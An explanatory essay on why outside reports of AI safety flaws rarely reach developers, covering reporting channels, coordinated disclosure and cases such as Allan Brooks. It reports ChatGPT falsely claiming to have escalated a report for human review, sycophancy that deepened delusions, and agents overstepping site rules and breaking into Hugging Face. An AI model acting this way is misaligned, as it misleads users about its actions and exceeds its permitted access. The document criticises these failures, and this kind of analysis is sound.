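# Why it is hard to report AI safety problems to developers, and what would make it easier

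## How an outside report is meant to reach an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models and offer them to the public, and outsiders regularly find problems that the developers' staff have missed. For example, a user notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or a researcher finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. There is no settled way to report these problems to the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and concluded that people often don't report problems at all, and that the reports they do make often lack critical details or never reach the right parties.

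Developers need outside reports because they cannot test a general-purpose model in every setting where people will use it, and some serious problems appear only in settings the developer did not anticipate. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff do not, for example about medicine or a particular language, and they are independent of the company.

### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

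"Flaw" is the broadest term in use. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. They give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability", usually with an attacker in mind.

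Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website, built on a developer's model. A parent mentions a child's age, asks about a painkiller twenty messages later, and the chatbot sometimes gives the adult dose. This behaviour is a flaw, even if no parent has asked the question yet, and it is a hazard because a child could be harmed. If a parent follows the advice and the child falls ill, that is an incident. If the parent reads the packet first and notices the mistake, it is a near miss. If a stranger can make the chatbot give everyone adult doses by hiding an instruction in a web page it reads, that weakness is a vulnerability.

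Others define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and lawmakers have their own definitions. The word "policy" in the definition of a flaw is also open to dispute, because someone has to decide what an AI system should not do. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative choice and that others may disagree with theirs.

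### Who reports, and through what

An outside report may come from a user who still has the conversation open, or from a user's relative who perhaps found the conversation later and has no account with the company. It may also come from an independent researcher, who looks for flaws deliberately and can usually supply results from repeated tests.

A reporter can also be an organisation that never chose to use the product. This has become more common with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by browsing websites or running code. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, described how the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia investigated and found edits by OpenAI agents that had ignored its rules for bots. Some of the edits were apparently meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. The foundation also found failed attempts to misuse a public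 note-taking tool in the same way. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September 2026. OpenAI sent these notices rather than receiving them, but they give a rough idea of how many organisations might have had something to report to it.

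Experience in other industries suggests it is worth hearing from all these groups. Wei and Heim cite a study of a hospital emergency department in which staff reports identified new incidents most often, but patients, their families and risk managers also helped identify them. They also cite research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% and added information to another 7% from other sources. Neither study concerns AI, but information about a chatbot's failures is probably at least as scattered, because many companies build products on the same few models.

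Outside reports can reach a developer through several channels, the simplest of which is a feedback button beside the chatbot's answer. Customer support handles all kinds of complaints, mostly about matters such as accounts and payments. A safety inbox is an email address for concerns about how a model behaves. A disclosure programme publicly invites people to report problems and sets rules for what testers may do. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for the reports it accepts.

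In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a good reporting channel as one that lets reporters stay anonymous and keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. They complain that many companies offer only an email address, which supports neither well.

### The five steps of a report

A successful report goes through five steps: discovery, choice of channel, scope check, triage, and a fix with notice to the reporter and others affected. These steps are adapted from *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which outlines how security reports get from the person who finds a weakness to the people who install the repair. The outline comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long acted as a go-between for researchers and software companies. It has no separate scope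 check, but for AI this should be its own step because developers' programmes accept some kinds of problem and reject others.

**Discovery.** Someone notices the problem and records enough detail for a stranger to reproduce it. Longpre and Appel propose that the reporter give the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, how the person accessed it and the person's location, which determines which laws apply. These details can be hard to provide. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. The parent on the pharmacy's website may not know which developer's model the site uses.

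The finder must also decide whether reporting is worth the effort. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) lists being busy first among the good reasons for doing nothing. Every extra question on a form makes reporting take longer, which gives a busy finder more reason not to do it.

**Choice of channel.** Unclear channels make it hard to know where to send a report. The parent could write to the pharmacy or to the developer, and the developer may have several addresses. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often keep two or three, each for a different kind of report, and that many of the AI researchers they talked to did not know what reporting routes existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people who find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) post them on social media. A wrong choice can be a crime when a model has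 produced sexual images of children, because merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Few reporting systems warn people of this.

In the scope check, the developer compares the report with the list of problems that the channel accepts. A true and serious report can fail here if the list is too narrow. Longpre and Appel note that developers who include AI systems in their bug bounties often limit the bounties to security problems, so a report about the wrong dose for a child might not qualify, while one about the hidden instruction in a web page would.

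Even a developer can find it hard to tell a security problem from a safety problem. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the case primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI needed time to work this out even with its own records, so outsiders can't reasonably be expected to choose the right category when they file a report.

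**Triage.** A person reads the report, tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is compared with the rest of the queue, and decides who must deal with it. If there are too few staff, reports wait or go unread. The work also takes judgement. Whoever reads the pharmacy report has to know that the difference between an adult's dose and a child's can matter a great deal, and which team can change the model's behaviour. It also helps to know whether the reporter has published the finding or is about to, since that changes how urgent it is. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical, yet hardly any of the forms in the survey ask for it.

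**Fix and notice.** The developer changes something, then tells the reporter and anyone else who needs to know. Under CERT/CC's division of labour, the reporter then confirms that the fix works, which isn't possible if the report went through a feedback button that sends no reply. Others who need to know may include the pharmacy, which has to warn its customers, and rival developers whose models behave the same way. A shortage of staff slows this step too, and unclear channels are again a problem, because a reporter who wants to warn a second developer must work out which channel to use there.

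### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

The model for these steps grew out of an emergency in 1988. On 2 November, the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student at Cornell University, began to spread through the research networks that preceded today's internet. By the next day, those networks were so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away, according to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM. Teams at several universities were analyzing the program, and each understood part of it. Two computer scientists at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, spent about 72 hours checking the proposed repairs and passing them on.

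They then recommended a permanent team, and the Computer Emergency Response Team started at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. Announcing the team a month later, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with such threats alone. The team would therefore build a network of technical experts, site managers, companies and government officials. It would also coordinate the work of finding and repairing vulnerabilities, so people who found a flaw in a piece of software had somewhere to report it.

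That second task grew, and Richard Pethia, who had run the team from the start, later told Communications of the ACM that it had built fast, secure channels into about 800 software development organisations. Coordinated disclosure became the custom around such channels. The finder tells the affected companies first, gives them a set time to fix the problem, and then publishes. The delay protects users from attackers who would exploit an unrepaired weakness, and the prospect of publication gives the companies a reason to act on the report.

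Companies did not always accept outside reports easily. CERT/CC often meets firms with nobody ready to receive a report, because they are small and new or because their engineers, though skilled, come from a field where internet security was never a concern. It compares their first reactions to the stages of grief, from denial through anger and bargaining to acceptance. After nearly three decades of this work, CERT/CC wrote that many disputes about disclosure have no single right answer.

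### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Some AI flaws are ordinary software bugs, and for those the older custom works as it stands. Others fit it badly.

Reports about a model can be hard to reproduce because its behaviour varies from run to run. Many software bugs appear every time someone follows the right steps, but a chatbot may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has an independent 1 in 50 chance of giving the adult dose in each conversation of the kind described. A triager who tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing nothing wrong. Closing the report as "could not reproduce" at that point would be sensible for many software bugs but a mistake here. The triager would need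 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, yet the chatbot would give about 20,000 wrong doses across a million such conversations.

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code. With an AI system, as CERT/CC notes, the fault may lie in the training data, the training algorithm or the model itself, where there may be no faulty line to correct. The developer may have to train the model further, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere, or add a filter for bad requests or answers, which will probably miss some. It is also hard to confirm that the fix worked, since even 149 clean answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%. However, a company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once, while the maker of a connected household device may have to replace the hardware.

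It can also be unclear whom to tell. The company whose product contains a software vulnerability is usually responsible for it, but AI flaws often carry over from one company's model to another's because developers build their systems in similar ways. CERT/CC ran into this problem with a weakness in classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Carefully altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC published a notice about the weakness but could not say who should fix it. The inventors of gradient descent had not built it into the affected products, and nobody had a list of the companies that had.

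The companies behind chatbots are easier to identify, but identifying them does not get a report to them. Longpre and colleagues found that developers do not by default share the reports they receive with each other, so a person who discovers a flaw in five companies' models has to report it five times.

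## What happens when an ordinary user tries to report harm

A user who has a bad experience with a chatbot may well report it to the chatbot first, because the conversation is already open and the chatbot answers immediately. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, did this in 2025 after OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn him into a delusion, and then wrote to the company's customer support. Neither attempt got him a useful answer, and the transcripts show what went wrong.

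### The Allan Brooks case

Brooks was a 47-year-old small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential, and that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger. The delusion lasted around three weeks, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

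With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, later read Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him. "Chatbot psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that a chatbot reinforces.

Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix the behaviour for other users, so he told ChatGPT that the company needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". "Prove to me you're self reporting," Brooks wrote, as quoted by Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. ChatGPT answered that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically set off a critical flag inside the system, and that it had also set one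 off manually. When Brooks asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT had made this up. It had no way to request a review by a person at OpenAI or to check whether an automatic system had flagged a conversation. The assurances were so insistent that Adler, who knew how these systems worked, began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

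Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered the full transcripts. He explained that ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security weaknesses. He feared that other people might not step away before they came to harm.

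After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, Brooks received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email. "This is a serious report of psychological harm," he wrote, and he asked OpenAI to pass it to its trust and safety team or its lawyers. The next message explained in general terms hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound confident, and advised him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or otherwise problematic answer.

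Brooks had noticed the problem, kept the evidence and found a way to contact the company, which is most of what anyone could ask of a user reporting harm. His report failed at triage, where a person or program mistook a case of psychological harm for a question about settings.

When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. In the statement Nolan printed, the spokesperson did not dispute Adler's account or mention the false assurances or the replies from support.

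### Why a chatbot is a poor guide to its maker's channels

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It can act outside the conversation only if the developer has connected it to a tool, such as a program that sends messages or files forms. To the user, "I have escalated this" looks the same whether or not such a tool exists. Pressing the model for proof, as Brooks did, only produces more text from the same model.

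The model may also have poor information about the company that runs it. Its answers about forms and email addresses come from its training text, which may be out of date, and from any instructions or search results the developer supplies.

Training can also push a model towards agreement. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), described a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people absurdly. OpenAI's staff traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Someone who tells a chatbot to report itself hopes to hear that it has, and a model trained this way is probably more likely to say so.

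Other users have described similar false assurances. Adler mentions a man in severe distress who believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. That same month, a user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure asked ChatGPT to save some writing. According to the user's complaint to a US regulator, in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, ChatGPT claimed that it had alerted human support and was contacting them every hour, and the user waited for help while their blood pressure rose. Another user's complaint, in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), alleges that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, falsely claimed to have reported 16 crashes.

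Chatbots also make the opposite mistake by sending people to real addresses when they have nothing to report. In a post on OpenAI's own forum, *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a self-described amateur recalled that ChatGPT praised them for asking rare questions, then announced that they had made a critical discovery and should report it to OpenAI's headquarters, which they did. Whoever reads the queue has to take the time to distinguish a message like that from Brooks's, which looks similar at first glance because it described a tractor beam and a threat to the world.

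### Complaints that end up with journalists

Some of these misdirected messages go to the press. In October 2026, *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) reported that 404 Media, a technology news site, had received dozens of tips over a few months, all clearly written by a chatbot. When Koebler asked the senders how they had found the site, they all said a chatbot had recommended it.

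One of them was a man in Russia who had lost 13 years of photos and messages when Instagram banned his account. He asked ChatGPT whether he could email Meta, Instagram's owner. ChatGPT said this was probably not possible. It eventually gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email for him in English. Another sender wanted several newsrooms to investigate why an iPhone had no Verizon signal.

At least one complaint was about ChatGPT itself. A man had been using a ChatGPT assistant called Captain NORBERTA for his business and had lost time double-checking its work. The email to 404 Media, which Captain NORBERTA wrote, came with three attachments, including a press release.

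This is one newsroom's account, and Koebler saw only a handful of the conversations behind the emails. But something similar had already happened to Kashmir Hill, a journalist at The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that people in psychological distress or caught up in conspiracy thinking should email Hill, and described her as "empathetic" and "grounded".

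Writing to a journalist is sometimes good advice. Brooks got nowhere with OpenAI's support team, but after The New York Times covered his story, Adler studied the transcript and OpenAI had to answer questions about it. Koebler was glad to receive some of the tips because they could be of public concern. But a newsroom cannot restore an account or retrain a model, and it can follow up only a few of the stories it is offered. A serious report of harm could easily get lost among complaints about phone service.

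### The emails that reached OpenAI's chief executive

Some users reached OpenAI's leaders without meaning to report anything. In March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, recalled that this "got it on our radar".

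These people would probably never have filled in a form to report harm, because they were delighted with the product. Only a reader who saw many such emails together suspected that something was wrong with the model.

OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

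OpenAI had tools that might have helped. It had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on classifiers that detect flattery and similar behaviour in a chatbot's replies, and had released them publicly. Adler ran them on the Brooks transcript. Landymore reported that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler criticised OpenAI for not connecting such signals to the rest of its safety work. A classifier can make mistakes, but figures this high across such a long conversation should have prompted a person to look at it.

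OpenAI did not fix the problem quickly after the March emails. On 25 April it released the flattering update, even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it felt off. Users complained loudly in public, and within two days the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. It was August before the company released a default model, GPT-5, that was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

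The public complaints probably worked faster because anyone could see the flattery by asking a silly question. A delusion that builds over weeks in a private conversation is much harder to show to other people.

Some cases also reached OpenAI through personal connections to employees, which most families do not have. In June, after Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk on protecting vulnerable users, employees told him about the difficult experiences of their relatives and friends.

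### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people who could not reach a developer complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Gizmodo obtained a year's complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total, through a public records request. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

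Many of these complaints had nothing to do with safety. People complained about subscriptions they could not cancel and cryptocurrency scams that used xAI's name. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints in which people alleged that a chatbot had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

Several complainants described trying and failing to reach a developer, though neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop counted how many people had this problem. A mother in Utah reported in March 2025 that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not raised it with OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. An Anthropic customer with a complaint about usage limits wrote that support had never answered. A user of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's chatbot, tried two of the company's email addresses, but got no response from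 the first and found that the second did not exist. Another person complained to OpenAI's support team that ChatGPT manipulated its users, and was told, much as Brooks had been, that models sometimes hallucinate.

The FTC removed the complainants' names before releasing the documents, so neither outlet could check the stories. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment to FedScoop, and xAI did not respond.

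The numbers also don't show how common such harm is, because most people would not think of writing to a trade regulator about a chatbot. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, but even a small fraction of them would be far more than the seven who complained.

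Some complaints are hard to believe as written. One person claimed that Google's chatbot had signed a $2.5 million investment commitment, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to pay a salary of $500,000. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false. But another complaint alleged that ChatGPT had convinced a man over three months that technology companies were considering him for jobs, and had produced two fake offer letters with salaries of $96,500 and $122,000. Perhaps a chatbot made similar promises to the first person, in which case a reader who dismissed the complaint would miss a real flaw.

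A complaint to the FTC is a poor substitute for a report to the developer. The agency does not respond to each complaint. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that complaints help it decide what to investigate and warn consumers about fraud trends, but did not say whether the agency was using them to investigate any AI company.

### What would help

Adler's first piece of advice to developers is not to mislead users about what their products can do. A chatbot that can't contact the company should therefore tell users so and direct them to a channel that works. The developer can put the correct answer in the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It also needs to test the result in long, emotional conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long ones. This change would have saved Brooks several hours of false hope, and it is probably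 the cheapest one available because it requires no new reviewers.

A working report function inside the chat would make it easier for users to report harm. The user could ask to make a report, see what the company would receive, and agree to send it. The function could attach the transcript, the time and the model version, which developers want and ordinary users struggle to supply.

The main objection is the volume of reports. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users filed a report each week, OpenAI would receive 80,000 a week. Letting the model file reports by itself could make this worse, given how readily ChatGPT has told people that they had made great discoveries. Requiring the user's agreement would stop some mistaken reports, but not those from users who believed what ChatGPT told them. Software could sort the reports first, but a person would have to check the ones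 it rejected, or people like Brooks would again get advice about their settings.

Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams appropriately. Brooks's first message mentioned a "severe psychological impact", and someone with some training in distress should know to pass such a message to a safety team instead of answering it from a template. The training would also have to cover reports from relatives, such as the mother in Utah, who was worried about someone else's conversation and may not have had a transcript to send. The number of reviewers matters too, but a large team would have failed Brooks just as badly without instructions for handling his case.

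Finally, every report should get a case number. Brooks asked ChatGPT for the status of his report because he had nowhere else to check. If OpenAI had told users that every real report gets a number, he might have realised that his report did not exist. The number would have to arrive by email or appear on an account page, because a chatbot that can invent a "high-severity incident" can also invent a case number. Numbers may also reduce duplicate reports. One person sent the FTC a second complaint about OpenAI, noting that they had received no confirmation number for the first.

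### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has mostly changed the model's behaviour and its own monitoring. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get alerts if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. ChatGPT also encouraged people to take breaks during long sessions. Adler had recommended a similar gentle nudge to end a long chat and start a new one. According to Platformer, OpenAI had 170 physicians and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses about mental health situations before releasing an updated model.

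The newer models do seem safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. It still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, the kind in which Brooks got into trouble. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

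The company faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Some users found the safer model cold, and that same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the model was not connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o. In March 2026 Futurism described a study of delusional conversations, most of which involved that model. The researchers found that GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions, but they had too little data to say which model was safer. By June a group of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI's effect on vulnerable users. ConsumerAffairs reported that the company told them it would cooperate and had strengthened its protections.

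The route for a user who wants to report harm has apparently changed much less. In mid-2026, *OpenAI Customer Service Contacts*, a guide by the consumer group Elliott Advocacy, listed a form in the help centre as the preferred route. It also listed a support chat, which starts with a virtual assistant and can pass unresolved problems to a person. Brooks had faced much the same arrangement a year earlier, and it works only if the person who eventually reads the message recognises it as a report of harm. As for ChatGPT's own directions, in October 2026 Koebler was still receiving emails it had drafted, though most of the ones he described were about other companies' products.

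## Where a researcher can send a finding

A professional researcher can usually supply repeated tests and knows not to ask a chatbot where to send them, but still has difficulty finding the right form or inbox.

### The survey of 12 reporting systems

A June 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Only four belong to developers: two forms at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Google. Most of the others belong to security organisations, such as CERT/CC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or to public databases of AI failures. One, a framework from the intergovernmental OECD, did not yet have a public form.

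For each system, the group noted which problems are in scope, what questions are on the form, whether the reporter can stay anonymous and what happens to the report. The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that does security research for the US government.

Between June and August 2025 the group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of them worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and 14 were academics. The experts saw early versions of FLARE-AI, a reporting tool the group was building, and commented on which questions a reporting form should include. Security researchers also used the tool to report real flaws they had found earlier.

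Many of the AI researchers did not know the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, or which one suited their finding. Even fewer knew of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE, which software security experts know much better. Researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, whether they could publish, and whom the recipient would tell. The answers vary among the 12 reporting systems, of which only 3 allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.

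Of the developers' four forms, only Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for reporting content had none of the three features, although it is the one OpenAI designed for general users.

Longpre and colleagues did not count how many researchers were unaware of each channel. Most of the people they consulted worked in North America or Europe, and the group had its own tool to promote. Still, the developers' pages make the finding easy to believe. The channels also keep changing. The group examined Anthropic's disclosure form in July 2025, but in May 2026, a month before the survey was published, Anthropic stopped taking reports there and redirected people to its bug bounty.

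### The channels each developer runs

Anthropic has published two different addresses for reporting jailbreaks in its models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists usersafety@anthropic.com. In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic asks people to write to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com instead. Two months later, it gave the first address again in a public summary of its safety practices. Anthropic doesn't explain on any of these pages whether the same people read both inboxes.

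Researchers have two more routes if the jailbreak works across many questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for such a jailbreak, but researchers must apply to join and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page from January 2026, had a form for reporting the same kind of jailbreak without applying.

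Anthropic has a separate programme for reporting jailbreaks that get one model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. The programme is on HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for other firms. When Anthropic announced the programme, it gave another address for comments on its cyber safeguards. Counting the two addresses for questions about the rules, Anthropic has five inboxes, more than the "two or three" that Longpre and colleagues found at a typical developer.

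Anthropic has sensible reasons for some of this. The people who repair its servers are probably not the people who retrain its models, and a detailed recipe for a pathogen should not sit in a general inbox. But an outside researcher has to know how the company divides its work to decide where to send a finding.

OpenAI has fewer routes. It runs two bug bounties on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. The older one covers security vulnerabilities and had rewarded 409 of them since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The newer one opened in March 2026 and covers safety and abuse problems. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI (2026) invited researchers to apply to the private campaigns it occasionally runs on particular harms, such as biological risks.

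Neither Meta nor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accepts jailbreaks in a security disclosure programme, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release.

The table below lists the channels, with the date of the page or test each entry is based on. A dash in the fourth column means the source mentions no acknowledgement.

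| Developer | Channel | Who may use it | Acknowledgement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Report content" form, for content that breaks its policies | General users and software developers | – | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd | Security researchers | – | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd | Researchers, by application | – | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private campaigns on particular harms | Accepted applicants | – | March 2026 |
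| Anthropic | Bug bounty on HackerOne, for security flaws | Anyone not under US sanctions | Within three business days | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, for jailbreaks and safety issues | Anyone who finds one | – | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | usersafety@anthropic.com, for jailbreaks and safety issues | Users of its services | – | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Form for universal biological jailbreaks | The public | – | January 2026 |
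| Anthropic | Model Safety Bug Bounty on HackerOne | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | – | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | – | August 2026 |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program form, for security and abuse | Users and researchers | – | January 2026 |
| Google | Thumbs-down button beside an answer | Users of the product | None | August 2026 |
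| Google | Form for legal complaints | The public | No guarantee of action | August 2026 |
| Meta | No jailbreak route, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | – | – | August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | safety@x.ai, for problems with its models | No limit mentioned | Automated reply | August 2026 |

Only Anthropic's security channel has a deadline for acknowledging a report. It isn't clear whether the deadline also covers emails about jailbreaks, since the same rules put jailbreaks outside the programme.

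Barton-Cooper and Gleave went further than the table, writing that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's public form seems to be an exception for biological weapons, but they did not mention it. Anthropic may have closed the form by August. If it was still open, two specialists writing about this problem missed it, which would support their broader complaint that the channels are hard to find.

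### Trying Google's feedback buttons

Google asks people to report unsafe answers from inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both ways of doing this. The first was the thumbs-down button, which let them label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". They received no acknowledgement and could not track the report.

The second was a form for legal problems, which required them to explain why the content was unlawful in their country. It came with a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Google's security programme directs people to this form to report illegal material such as sexual images of children. But much of what a jailbreak produces may be dangerous without being unlawful, and few researchers could say confidently which laws an answer breaks.

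Neither route had a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak. Suppose a researcher discovers that disguising a request in a certain way gets harmful answers to 40 questions. The researcher can mark each answer as unsafe, but has nowhere to explain what they have in common. Google's staff might block some of those answers and leave the method working. They may well read the feedback and find the pattern themselves, but the researcher would never know.

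Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), two Google vice presidents, explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google prefers feedback inside the product because it records details such as the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and then carry out long-term training across the whole model. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google wants to hear about jailbreaks but does not think a reward programme is the right way to report them.

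The argument about details is good because a button that records them automatically saves work on both sides. But the button helps only people using a product that has it. A researcher testing a model through its programming interface, or a parent using a pharmacy's chatbot built on the model, may not have one. Google could also keep the automatic details and add a receipt and a box for describing the method.

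Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the other part of the argument, that fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work. They point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides could be right, since a developer can add a filter quickly while it prepares slower changes to the model. But someone has to send the examples to the team that builds the filter.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. Gleave can do this because FAR.AI already works with many developers. Anthropic's July 2026 list of ways to report a problem even includes informal contact with the research community. Talking to someone who knows the system may be the best way to explain a complicated finding, and companies should not discourage it. But a student with the same finding and no contacts at the company can't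 use this route, and it stops working when a contact changes jobs.

### What the companies promised

Developers have publicly committed to encouraging outside reporting at least twice. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in voluntary commitments at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour. They would do this by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for AI systems, or by adding those systems to their existing bug bounties. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, agreed to give outsiders incentives to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities". Neither text required companies to answer reports or make their reporting channels easy to find.

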